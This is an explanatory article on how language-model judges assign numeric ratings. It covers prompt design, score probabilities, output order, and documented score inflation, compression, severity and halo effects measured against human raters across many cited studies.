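# Numeric rating scales for LLM judges: inflated scores, reasons before scores, and agreement with human ratings

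## How a language model comes to give a text a score from 1 to 5

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use such models to answer questions, summarise articles and draft essays, and then need to know how good the output is. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare the wording of an output with that of a reference text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of the field, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that these measures often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Human raters catch these qualities, but they are slow and expensive. Since 2023, many researchers and companies have therefore given the grading to another language model, which receives the text with written criteria and returns a verdict. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the model that grades is the judge.

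A judge can be an ordinary chat model with a suitable prompt or a model trained specially for grading. Li and colleagues describe either kind as a function whose inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and sometimes a reference text. Its outputs are a result, an explanation, and feedback on how to improve the item. Many prompts leave out the feedback, and some also leave out the explanation. The result may be a ranking or a label, but a whole number from 1 to 5 is common.

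### What goes into the prompt

*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) divides a judge's prompt into four parts: a description of the rating task, a definition of the quality being rated and the criteria for rating it, the text itself, and a sentence that prompts the model for a rating. Commercial templates have a similar structure. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* requires customers to supply criteria, a rating scale with explanations, and the texts. Evaluation steps and worked examples are optional, though Google suggests starting with five to ten examples.

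The rubric consists of the criteria and the level descriptions, which are sentences explaining what each score means. In Google's sample rubric for summaries, a summary that includes information from outside its source gets a 1, and one that keeps to the source but ignores the instructions gets a 2. The descriptions of 4 and 5 list the same four qualities, so they differ only in their labels, "Good" and "Very good".

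Some prompts include a reference answer. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) supplies one that would deserve a 5, so that the judge can compare the text with it and doesn't have to solve the task itself.

The prompt also fixes an output format, because a program has to extract the score from the judge's response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) has the judge put its rating in double square brackets. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which studies judges that take images as well as text, requires a last line with the word "Score", a colon and one integer. The fixed marker lets the program distinguish the score from any other digits in the judge's analysis, such as those in "Step 2" or "5 charts".

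### Grading one text or choosing between two

A judge can also compare two texts and name the better one. Google's template for comparing coherence uses the same definition of coherence as its template for scoring, but replaces the five levels with three possible answers, "A", "SAME" and "B".

Grading each text on its own takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair when there are many texts. For each question, ten chatbots require 10 single grades or 45 pairwise comparisons, and a hundred require 100 or 4,950. But a judge grading a single text has nothing to compare it with, which is why Kim and colleagues call absolute grading the harder task. Zheng and colleagues add that single grades may miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when someone replaces the judge model.

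Pairwise choice also has a weakness, because the order of the two texts can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was deliberately hard, and all three models date from 2023 or before.

A judge's scores can be inconsistent with its comparisons. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give text A a 5 and text B a 4 and still fail to choose A when it compares the two side by side.

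### Early history

Researchers developed scale-based judging in 2023, using models that are now several generations old. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and prompted the judge to give a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used a 1-to-5 scale for qualities such as the coherence of a summary. The model first turns the criteria into evaluation steps, then fills in a form with only the number. Kim and colleagues followed with Prometheus, an open judge with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 responses under about 1,000 rubrics, each describing every score from 1 to 5. They included 20,000 responses at each score to avoid biasing the judge towards any one of them.

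### The rubric from poor to excellent

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for judges that work with images, includes a five-level rubric that is still in use. Kumar and colleagues print a slightly shorter version in the appendix to their 2026 study. The original rubric is condensed below.

| Score | Response to the instruction | Relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness | Creativity and granularity |
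| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Poor | Departs from it and fails to address the query | Lacking | Absent or poorly executed |
| 2, Fair | Addresses it in part | Evident shortcomings in at least one | Lacking depth |
| 3, Average | Addresses it adequately | Fair | Basic, perhaps unsophisticated |
| 4, Good | Well aligned with it | High | Creative, with a nuanced understanding |
| 5, Excellent | Adheres to it perfectly | Excellent | Excellent |

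Granularity here means specific detail, so the rubric covers five qualities, one more than its summary usually mentions. The 2024 wording is a little fuller than the 2026 version, which drops, for instance, the closing sentence on level 5 about an "insightful, detailed, and thorough answer". None of the five descriptions mentions a picture, and the rubric suits plain text equally well. Its qualities also resemble those in the MT-Bench prompt, which are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

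The judge has to combine these qualities into a single digit, and the rubric has no rule for weighing one against another. A correct, complete and entirely uninventive answer matches level 4 on accuracy but a much lower level on creativity. This seems to matter in an example from Chen and colleagues. The picture shows a small toy train in a park, the question is who the train was built for, and the answer is that it was built for children to play with. Gemini's analysis described the answer as relevant, accurate and creative, and Gemini gave it a 5. GPT-4V's analysis also described it as accurate but noted only minor creativity, and GPT-4V gave it a 4. It is hard to say how much creativity an answer to that question should show.

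### From prompt to digit

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a single digit. At each step, it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text. The process then repeats, so no token can depend on the tokens after it.

The score is one of these tokens. Once the judge has written "Score:", each of the digits from 1 to 5 has some probability of coming next, and these five numbers are the score probabilities. Suppose they are as follows:

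| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

If the judge always picks the most likely token, it prints a 4 every time. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it prints a 4 in half of all runs and a 3 in one run out of five. Another judge might give the 4 a probability of 0.99 and print the same digit. Kumar and colleagues observe that a user who sees only the "4" cannot tell the two situations apart.

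The probabilities also allow a score between the whole numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, which goes back to Liu and colleagues: rescale the five probabilities so that they sum to 1, multiply each score by its probability, and add up the products. For the judge in the table this comes to

0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.6.

The same arithmetic works on other scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge on a scale from 0 to 100. In its example, the judge gives 30 a probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, so the score is 34.

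A score's probability describes how likely the model is to write that score next. A probability of 0.50 for a score of 4 does not mean that human raters would agree with a 4 half of the time. Measuring their agreement requires collecting human ratings.

### Reasons before the score or after it

Each token depends only on earlier ones, so the position of the score in the output determines what can influence it. Under a score-only prompt, the judge writes only the number. Under a score-first prompt, it writes the number and then its reasons, and under a reason-first prompt, it writes the reasons and then the number. Chiang and Lee call these three "score only", "rate-explain" and "analyze-rate".

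When a prompt asks for reasons before the score, the judge's analysis becomes part of the text on which the model bases the probability of each score. If the judge has written that a summary omits the main event, low scores may well become more likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, proposed early on that a judge should produce several pieces of evidence before it assigns a rating.

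If a prompt asks for the score first, the model writes its reasons too late for them to affect the score. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), in which models rate the truthfulness of statements from 0 to 100, raises the concern that the model will probably write an explanation to match the score it has already given. Such an explanation may read well but give no information about how the model chose the score.

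Score-first and score-only prompts can produce different scores. The request for reasons comes before everything the judge writes, so it can shift the score even though reasons written after the score cannot. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model which has to explain its rating tends towards ratings that are easy to explain. A related experiment in *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) also suggests that instructions affect the whole output. Models had to select passages as evidence and write an explanation in a particular language, in either order. The passages selected under the two orders overlapped heavily, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.87 (the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct passages across the two sets). The paper attributes this to the language instruction, which comes before both parts and so influences both.

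The order of the output matters, and it can differ from the order of the instructions. In a prompt from *BoRP* (2026), the judge is to formulate a rationale in step 2 and assign a score "based on that rationale" in step 3, but the required output is a single line that starts with the score. An ordinary model under this prompt writes the score before any of the rationale, so the paper rightly labels the prompt "Score-then-Reason". Google's pairwise template for coherence has a similar problem, with the choice in step 4 and the reasoning in step 5.

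Some judges, such as Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B in the study by Kumar and colleagues, write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. Even when the prompt asks for the score first, these models give it only after that reasoning, so the prompt may work more like one that asks for reasons first. Results on prompt order from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 therefore may not apply to them.

### Inflation, compression and poor ranking

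Whatever the prompt, a judge's scores can differ from human scores in several ways, and a single figure for "agreement" tends to blur them. Take five essays and three imaginary judges:

| Essay | Human score | Inflated judge | Compressed judge | Poorly ranking judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
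| Average | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The inflated judge gives every essay one point too many. It still ranks the essays correctly, and its scores correlate perfectly with the human scores because correlation ignores a constant shift. If the extra point is known, it can be subtracted. The compressed judge has the right average but uses only two of the five scores, so essay E, the best of the set, ties with two weaker ones. Stretching the scores afterwards would not break those ties. The poorly ranking judge gives the same five scores as the human rater, but to the wrong essays. Its correlation with the human scores is only 0.23, and adjusting the scale cannot correct its ranking.

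Real judges show the same faults. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared language models with teachers on several criteria. The GPT models gave higher average ratings than the teachers on every criterion, which is score inflation. LLaMA 3 came close to the teachers' averages, but its ratings clustered around the midpoint, which is compression. CogVLM, a vision-language model, shows poor ranking. In 2024 tests by Chen and colleagues, its 1-to-5 scores had an average correlation of only 0.028 with human ratings. Most of its scores were also around 4, so one judge can have more than one of these faults.

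## How judges spread their scores: too high, too narrow, or harsh

Three quantities describe how a judge's scores differ from human scores for the same texts.

- The mean difference is the judge's average score minus the human average. A positive value means score inflation, and a negative value means that the judge is harsher than people.
- The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human scores. (The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average.) A ratio below 1 means compression.
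- The error by level is the judge's score minus the human score, averaged separately over the texts that people gave a 1, the texts they gave a 2, and so on.

For the three imaginary judges in the previous section, which graded the same five essays, the values are:

| Judge | Mean difference | Spread ratio | Error at human 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflated | +1.0 | 1.00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
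| Compressed | 0 | 0.48 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Poorly ranking | 0 | 1.00 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The poorly ranking judge has a spread ratio of 1, but it still scores the weakest essay too high and the best one too low, much as the compressed judge does. This happens with any judge that ranks imperfectly. If r is the judge's correlation with the human scores and q is the spread ratio, the best-fit line for the errors against the human scores has a slope of r × q − 1. For the poorly ranking judge that is 0.23 × 1 − 1 = −0.77, and for the compressed judge it is −0.58. Statisticians use the term "regression to the mean" for the part of this pattern that comes from imperfect correlation. Errors by level are therefore weak evidence of compression unless the spread ratio is also below 1 or there is a second set of human scores to check against.

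A small mean difference can also hide large errors in both directions. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts. Four were lenient, Grok 4.3 the least so, with a signed error of +2.01%. But its average absolute error, which ignores direction, was 13.03 percentage points, the worst of the five. The fifth judge, GPT-5.4, was slightly harsh, with a signed error of −1.12% and an average absolute error of 10.21 points.

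### High scores and inflated scores

A judge that gives mostly 4s and 5s may have received good texts. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate one preferred and one rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The preferred answers often scored above 8. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for grading, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

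The judges gave the preferred and rejected answers nearly the same scores, which led to many ties. The paper describes these scores as inflated, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because it had no human scores on the same scale and a rejected answer may just be the worse of two good ones.

The same paper lists average scores for FLASK, a set of 2,001 chatbot answers that both people and GPT-4 graded from 1 to 5. The human average was 3.81 and GPT-4's was 3.62. Both are well above the midpoint of 3, but GPT-4 was harsher than the people and spread its scores more widely. On another set, BiGGen Bench, the averages were 3.49 for people and 3.17 for GPT-4. That gap is hard to interpret because the human average covers 2,780 answers and GPT-4's covers 68,805.

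Newer judges can also inflate scores mildly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), people used a chatbot to produce images, job-application messages and funny acronyms, and GPT-5 graded the results from 1 to 5. Three human raters graded 54 submissions per task. On work produced with GPT models, GPT-5's scores averaged 3.85 and the human scores averaged 3.52. The gap was about half as large on work produced with Claude models. GPT-5 may favour its own model family, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The human scores are also a noisy reference, since the average rank correlation between raters was only 0.30.

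Older judges could be extremely harsh. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B grade 1,783 argumentative school essays from 1 to 6. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.90, more than two points below the human raters. Llama-2 was less harsh but never gave more than a 4. Both models used a narrower range of scores than the human raters.

| Judge | Texts and scale | Human average | Judge average | Mean difference | Spread ratio |
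| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | School essays, 1–6 | 4.26 | 1.90 | −2.36 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2 70B | School essays, 1–6 | 4.26 | 3.62 | −0.64 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | Chatbot answers (FLASK), 1–5 | 3.81 | 3.62 | −0.19 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | Work produced with GPT models, 1–5 | 3.52 | 3.85 | +0.33 | not given |
| GPT-5 | Work produced with Claude models, 1–5 | 3.40 | 3.56 | +0.15 | not given |

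The last difference is 0.15 and not 0.16 because Morabito and colleagues calculated it before rounding the averages.

*Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) also reports a slightly harsh judge, which typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the average of three human annotators. The paper attributes this to the judge penalising correct answers more strictly when the justification was faulty.

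### Which scores judges prefer

A judge that always gives a 4 has the same average as one that gives equal numbers of 3s and 5s, but their score distributions differ. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) plots the score distributions of five judges on FLASK and BiGGen Bench next to the human ones. The rubrics had five levels, and the judges wrote feedback before the score. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. Mistral-Small 24B gave 4s more often than people did, and GPT-4o also tended to give 4s. The judges graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so these differences must come from the judges.

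Smaller models do not necessarily avoid the ends of the scale. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 1-to-5 ratings of 1,600 news summaries from 17 open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. Together, the models used all five scores, as the human raters did, but in different proportions. This is a weak test of compression, because a score counts as used even if only one model gave it once.

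Essay grading is a clearer case of clustering. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B grade separate traits of practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admission test, from 0 to 6. The model's scores stayed near the middle, while the human scores covered more of the range. However, there were only 48 essays, and the researchers assigned the human trait scores themselves.

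Some judges use the middle of the scale too little. *PRAIB* (2026) compared the ratings that five models and human peer reviewers gave research papers on a scale from 1 to 10. About 77% of the human ratings were between 3 and 6, and all five models gave those scores much less often. DeepSeek was too extreme, with ratings clustered at 2 and 8, while Gemma's ratings were much higher overall than the humans'. GPT-5 came closest to the human distribution.

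The same models can also bunch their scores in the middle of the scale for one quality and not for another. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had language models score texts for sentiment, toxicity and political leaning. For political leaning, the models put 44% to 67% of the texts in the middle category, depending on the scale, compared with 19% in the human labels. For sentiment, they used the middle slightly less often than people did. Assuming that a judge's spread on one criterion will hold for another is therefore risky.

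### Severity in an audit of twelve essay judges

The most detailed evidence on severity comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), in which 12 models from four providers graded 2,377 student essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data. Of the essays, 977 were in Portuguese and followed the format of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM graders give 0 to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1000. The other 1,400 were in English and came from four sets of ASAP, a public collection that Kundu and Barbosa had also used.

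Every judge graded every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English part began. Because all judges graded the same essays, differences between their averages cannot come from differences in the texts. A limit of 100 tokens per response left no room to give reasons before the score, so the results may not hold for prompts that ask for reasons first.

Sunkavalli estimated severity with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing human examiners. Cong and colleagues used the same kind of model for their summary ratings and give its formula:

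log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side compares the probability of one score with that of the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the text, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the criterion, and τ the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. A higher ρ makes every step up the scale less likely for any text. In the audit, the model's severity ranking of the judges matched their ranking by average score, so the table below gives mean differences in points. The last column gives each difference averaged over the four English sets, as a percentage of the score range.

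| Judge | Mean difference on ENEM (0–1000) | Correlation with human scores on ENEM | Mean difference on ASAP (% of range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | .49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | not tested |
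| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18.4 |

Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human reference on ENEM. The mildest and harshest judges were 219 points apart, or about 44 points per competency, which is more than one 40-point step on the rubric. Yet all the correlations with human scores are between .47 and .56, so correlation alone would not reveal the gap to someone choosing between Llama 3.3 (.50) and Sonnet 4.6 (.53).

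The gap can change whether an essay passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite. Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change how the judges rank by agreement with humans. The largest reversal was well within what chance could produce, so the test did not show that severity affects the choice of judge.

The human scores for the ENEM essays come from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters. If those raters were generous, the judges would look harsher than they are, though the differences between judges would stay the same. The English essays provide a firmer reference because two trained raters scored each one. All 11 remaining judges were harsher than the human raters on all four sets of English essays. The two humans' averages differed by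 no more than 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

A judge's severity also depends on the material. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but on the English ones it was harsher than the human raters by 19% of the range. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges' severity ranking stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. A figure such as −56 for Sonnet 4.5 therefore describes that model with one rubric and one kind of essay.

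### Shifts between model versions

The 12 judges include five pairs of an older and a newer model, and severity changed in every pair by more than chance would explain.

| Change of model | Change in average ENEM score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

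Updates do not consistently make a model harsher or more lenient, even within one family. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' average score would drop by 133 points even if their writing had not changed.

Agreement with human scores also changed measurably in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's hypothesis that only severity would change. Regrading the same essays with both versions is a more direct check for such shifts. In simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100.

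All the models ran on one commercial platform, so some of each shift could come from how the platform runs a model rather than the model itself. Either way, the effect on the scores is the same for a user of the platform.

### The halo test and its reversal

Sunkavalli also tested for halo, the tendency of a general impression to affect the scores on all criteria. The test uses residuals instead of raw scores, because good writers tend to do well on all five competencies and their raw scores would correlate even without halo. A residual is the difference between the score a judge gave and the score the Rasch model predicts from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. If a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to do so on argument, organisation and the rest, the residuals correlate, and their average correlation measures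 halo.

On the Portuguese essays, the judges had an average halo of .26. Sunkavalli compared them with the trained human raters of two English sets, who averaged .15. The pre-registered criterion was a difference of more than .10, and the judges exceeded that by only .016. Taken at face value, this meant language models show more halo than trained people.

But the comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics. After the main study, Sunkavalli had the judges grade the English sets on the same traits as the human raters and analysed both groups together. The result reversed:

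| English essay set | Judges' halo (median) | Judges' halo (range) | Two human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | .19 | .07–.36 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .27–.58 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, but the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. The same human raters had halo values between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analysed them on their own and between .36 and .59 when the judges were included. Sunkavalli also commissioned the second test only after seeing the first result, and treats the comparison between judges and humans as unresolved. A clearer finding is that grading each competency in a separate request roughly halved the judges' halo, from a median of .31 to .16, in a test with six of the cheaper models.

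### Errors at the ends of the scale

Score compression is most harmful when extreme scores matter most. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 597 such drawings, with about 100 for each human score. The even split matters because in an ordinary sample a judge could look accurate just by avoiding rare scores.

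GPT-5 did best of the four, coming within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about as often as a vision model trained specially for the task. But it was often wrong at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5. Gemini and Claude showed the same pattern more strongly, and it appeared again when GPT-5 scored a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

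Some of this is unavoidable, since an error on a true 0 can only go up and an error on a true 5 can only go down. For comparison, the specially trained vision model made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, against 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than one might expect from the counts for the extreme scores alone.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but tends to avoid extreme scores. This fits the low scores, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the true 0s and to only two of the true 1s. It could pick out drawings that might deserve a 0 but gave that score too rarely. The conclusion fits the high scores less well, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the true 5s and to 26 of the true 4s, and so could hardly tell the two apart. If it had only been avoiding 5s, it would have given fewer to both groups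 but still more to the true 5s.

The judges in the essay audit showed a similar pattern. On the Portuguese essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Regression to the mean would produce some of this even without compression. To control for this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first human rater's score and measured the judges' error against the second rater's score. An essay that the first rater had scored too low by accident would then no longer make the judges look too generous.

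Compression remained clear on two of the four sets, where all 11 judges showed it. It was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives. So whether judges score weak essays too high and strong ones too low depends on the task. Where they do, adding the same number of points to every score cannot correct the error, because its size and direction vary along the scale.

Grouping answers by the judge's score and averaging the human scores within each group makes the human scores look more compressed than they are, for the same statistical reason. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) used this method and reports that people gave higher scores than the judge at the low end and slightly lower ones at the high end. Comparing the standard deviations of the human and judge scores would avoid the problem.

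### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for high scores is that the texts are good. Girrbach and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they did not test, that most answers look strong when a judge sees them one at a time without a reference answer. Human ratings of the same texts can show how much of a high average comes from the quality of the texts. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the human average for work produced with GPT models was 0.52 above the midpoint, and GPT-5's average was another 0.33 higher, a difference that the quality of the texts cannot explain.

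Compression could come from caution under uncertainty. If a 3, a 4 and a 5 are equally plausible scores for a text, a 4 is the safest choice because it can be wrong by at most one point. If a judge always chose the score with the smallest expected squared error, its spread ratio would be about equal to its correlation with the human scores, so a judge with a correlation of .5 would use about half the human spread. The old essay judges compressed their scores less than that. GPT-3.5 had a correlation of .23 with the first human rater and a spread ratio of 0.67, and Llama-2 had .59 and 0.79. Caution might explain part of their narrow range, but it cannot explain DeepSeek's ratings of research papers, which avoided the middle.

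Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of this explanation. The first was that GPT-5 might choose middle scores because it had no examples of drawings that score 0 or 5, so they added 30 graded drawings to the prompt, five for each score. This helped considerably at the high end and a little at the low end. The second was that medical wording might make the model less likely to give strong judgments. When they removed that wording and described the task as a general rating of image quality, the scores got worse.

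| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average absolute error | True 0s scored correctly | True 5s scored correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical rubric | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Clinical rubric and 30 graded drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Rubric without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The lack of examples therefore caused some of the low scores, at least for true 5s, and medical caution probably wasn't a cause. With examples, nearly half of the true 5s still scored too low, so something else must also contribute.

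Another proposed cause is that developers usually train chat models on human preferences, and a model that has learned to please might grade generously. This doesn't work well as a general explanation, since nearly all of the judges in the essay audit were harsher than people. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the same training narrows the range of scores, because human raters tend to avoid extreme scores and models may have picked up the habit from them. A direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training on texts with human scores. The shifts between Sonnet versions show that severity can change a great deal within one model family, but they don't show which step in training changed it.

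Models may also favor particular numbers because some ratings are probably much more common than others in their training data. There is some evidence for the preference itself. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, scores clustered at midpoints and whole numbers. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the scores of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 judges depended strongly on the range in the prompt, such as 2 to 4, and that models of the same family had similar biases. The paper then contrasted the probabilities from two related models so that a preference for certain numbers would largely cancel out. This raised the rank correlation with human scores by up to 11.7% on average across different ranges.

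That result is good evidence that a judge's scores partly reflect a preference for certain numbers rather than the quality of the text, but it does not show where the preference comes from. Li, Dou and colleagues leave the same question open for the judges that favoured 4s and 5s, and suggest analysing the training data to answer it.

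## Relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness and creativity: one score or four

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to explain the seasons to a child. The answer compares the Earth to a traveller walking around a campfire, who is warm where the path runs close to the fire and cold where it runs farther away. The answer stays on topic, covers all four seasons and uses a memorable image, but it wrongly attributes the seasons to the Earth's distance from the sun. Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is closest to the sun in early January, during the northern winter.

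The five-level rubric of Chen and colleagues doesn't determine a score for this answer. Level 2 covers answers with evident shortcomings in relevance, accuracy or comprehensiveness, so the false claim alone seems enough for a 2. But a level 2 answer also lacks depth in creativity, and this one is inventive. Level 4 fits its relevance and creativity but requires a high degree of accuracy. Level 3 means a fair level of every quality, which doesn't describe any of this answer's qualities. The prompt includes an instruction to "weigh" the factors but gives no weights.

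One judge could therefore give a 2 and another a 4, and both could cite the rubric. Using a stronger model or scoring repeatedly cannot fix this, because whoever writes the rubric has to supply the missing rule for weighing the criteria. Some prompts also leave no record of how the judge weighed them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives the judge an unweighted list of criteria and requires one whole number from 1 to 5 with no rationale.

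### Relevance

Separate scores would show where the campfire answer fails, if judges can assess each criterion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, tested judges on 200 solutions to creative problem-solving tasks. Each solution has six steps, from listing the challenges in a future scenario to writing an action plan. Two human experts scored the solutions on 20 criteria. The judges were Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

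The table shows their agreement with the experts as quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. "Direct" means the judge read the solution itself. "From notes" means it saw only another model's notes on the solution, a method explained under creativity below.

| Criterion | Score range | Direct | From notes |
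| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of distinct solutions | 0–8 | .71 | .83 |
| Elaboration of the solutions | 0–16 | .32 | .70 |
| Originality of the solutions | 0–16 | .32 | .70 |
| Relevance of the evaluation criteria | 0–15 | .08 | .54 |
| Correct use of those criteria | 0–5 | .46 | .94 |
| Relevance of the action plan | 1–5 | .07 | .54 |
| Average of all 20 criteria | | .24 | .64 |

Relevance should be the easiest of the four qualities to check, since a judge needs only the question and the answer. The very low direct figures probably reflect this particular task, where scoring an action plan's relevance means relating it to a problem chosen four steps earlier in a long text. The two experts had an overall reliability of .84, but the paper has no separate figure for relevance.

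The judge also has to be given the question. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to score the "usefulness" of short stories, defined partly as consistency with the initial request. The template includes the story but not the request. The judge's usefulness scores showed no significant correlation with human scores, which is to be expected if the judge was not given the request.

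### Accuracy

To mark down the campfire answer, a judge has to know what causes the seasons or have a reference answer that explains it. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct answer to each multiple-choice question and has it record correctness as true or false. The explanation's relevance gets a separate score from 0 to 5, so a relevant explanation cannot make up for a wrong answer.

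Without such help, raters can fail to mark down false content. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote explanations for film recommendations. Some prompts described how the system had chosen the film. Others gave neither this nor the viewer's history, and the model made up a viewing history or a taste in films. 216 people and 14 judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements. People gave one group of invented explanations an average of 3.63, compared with 3.12 for the factual baseline. The judges' averages were 3.55 and 2.61.

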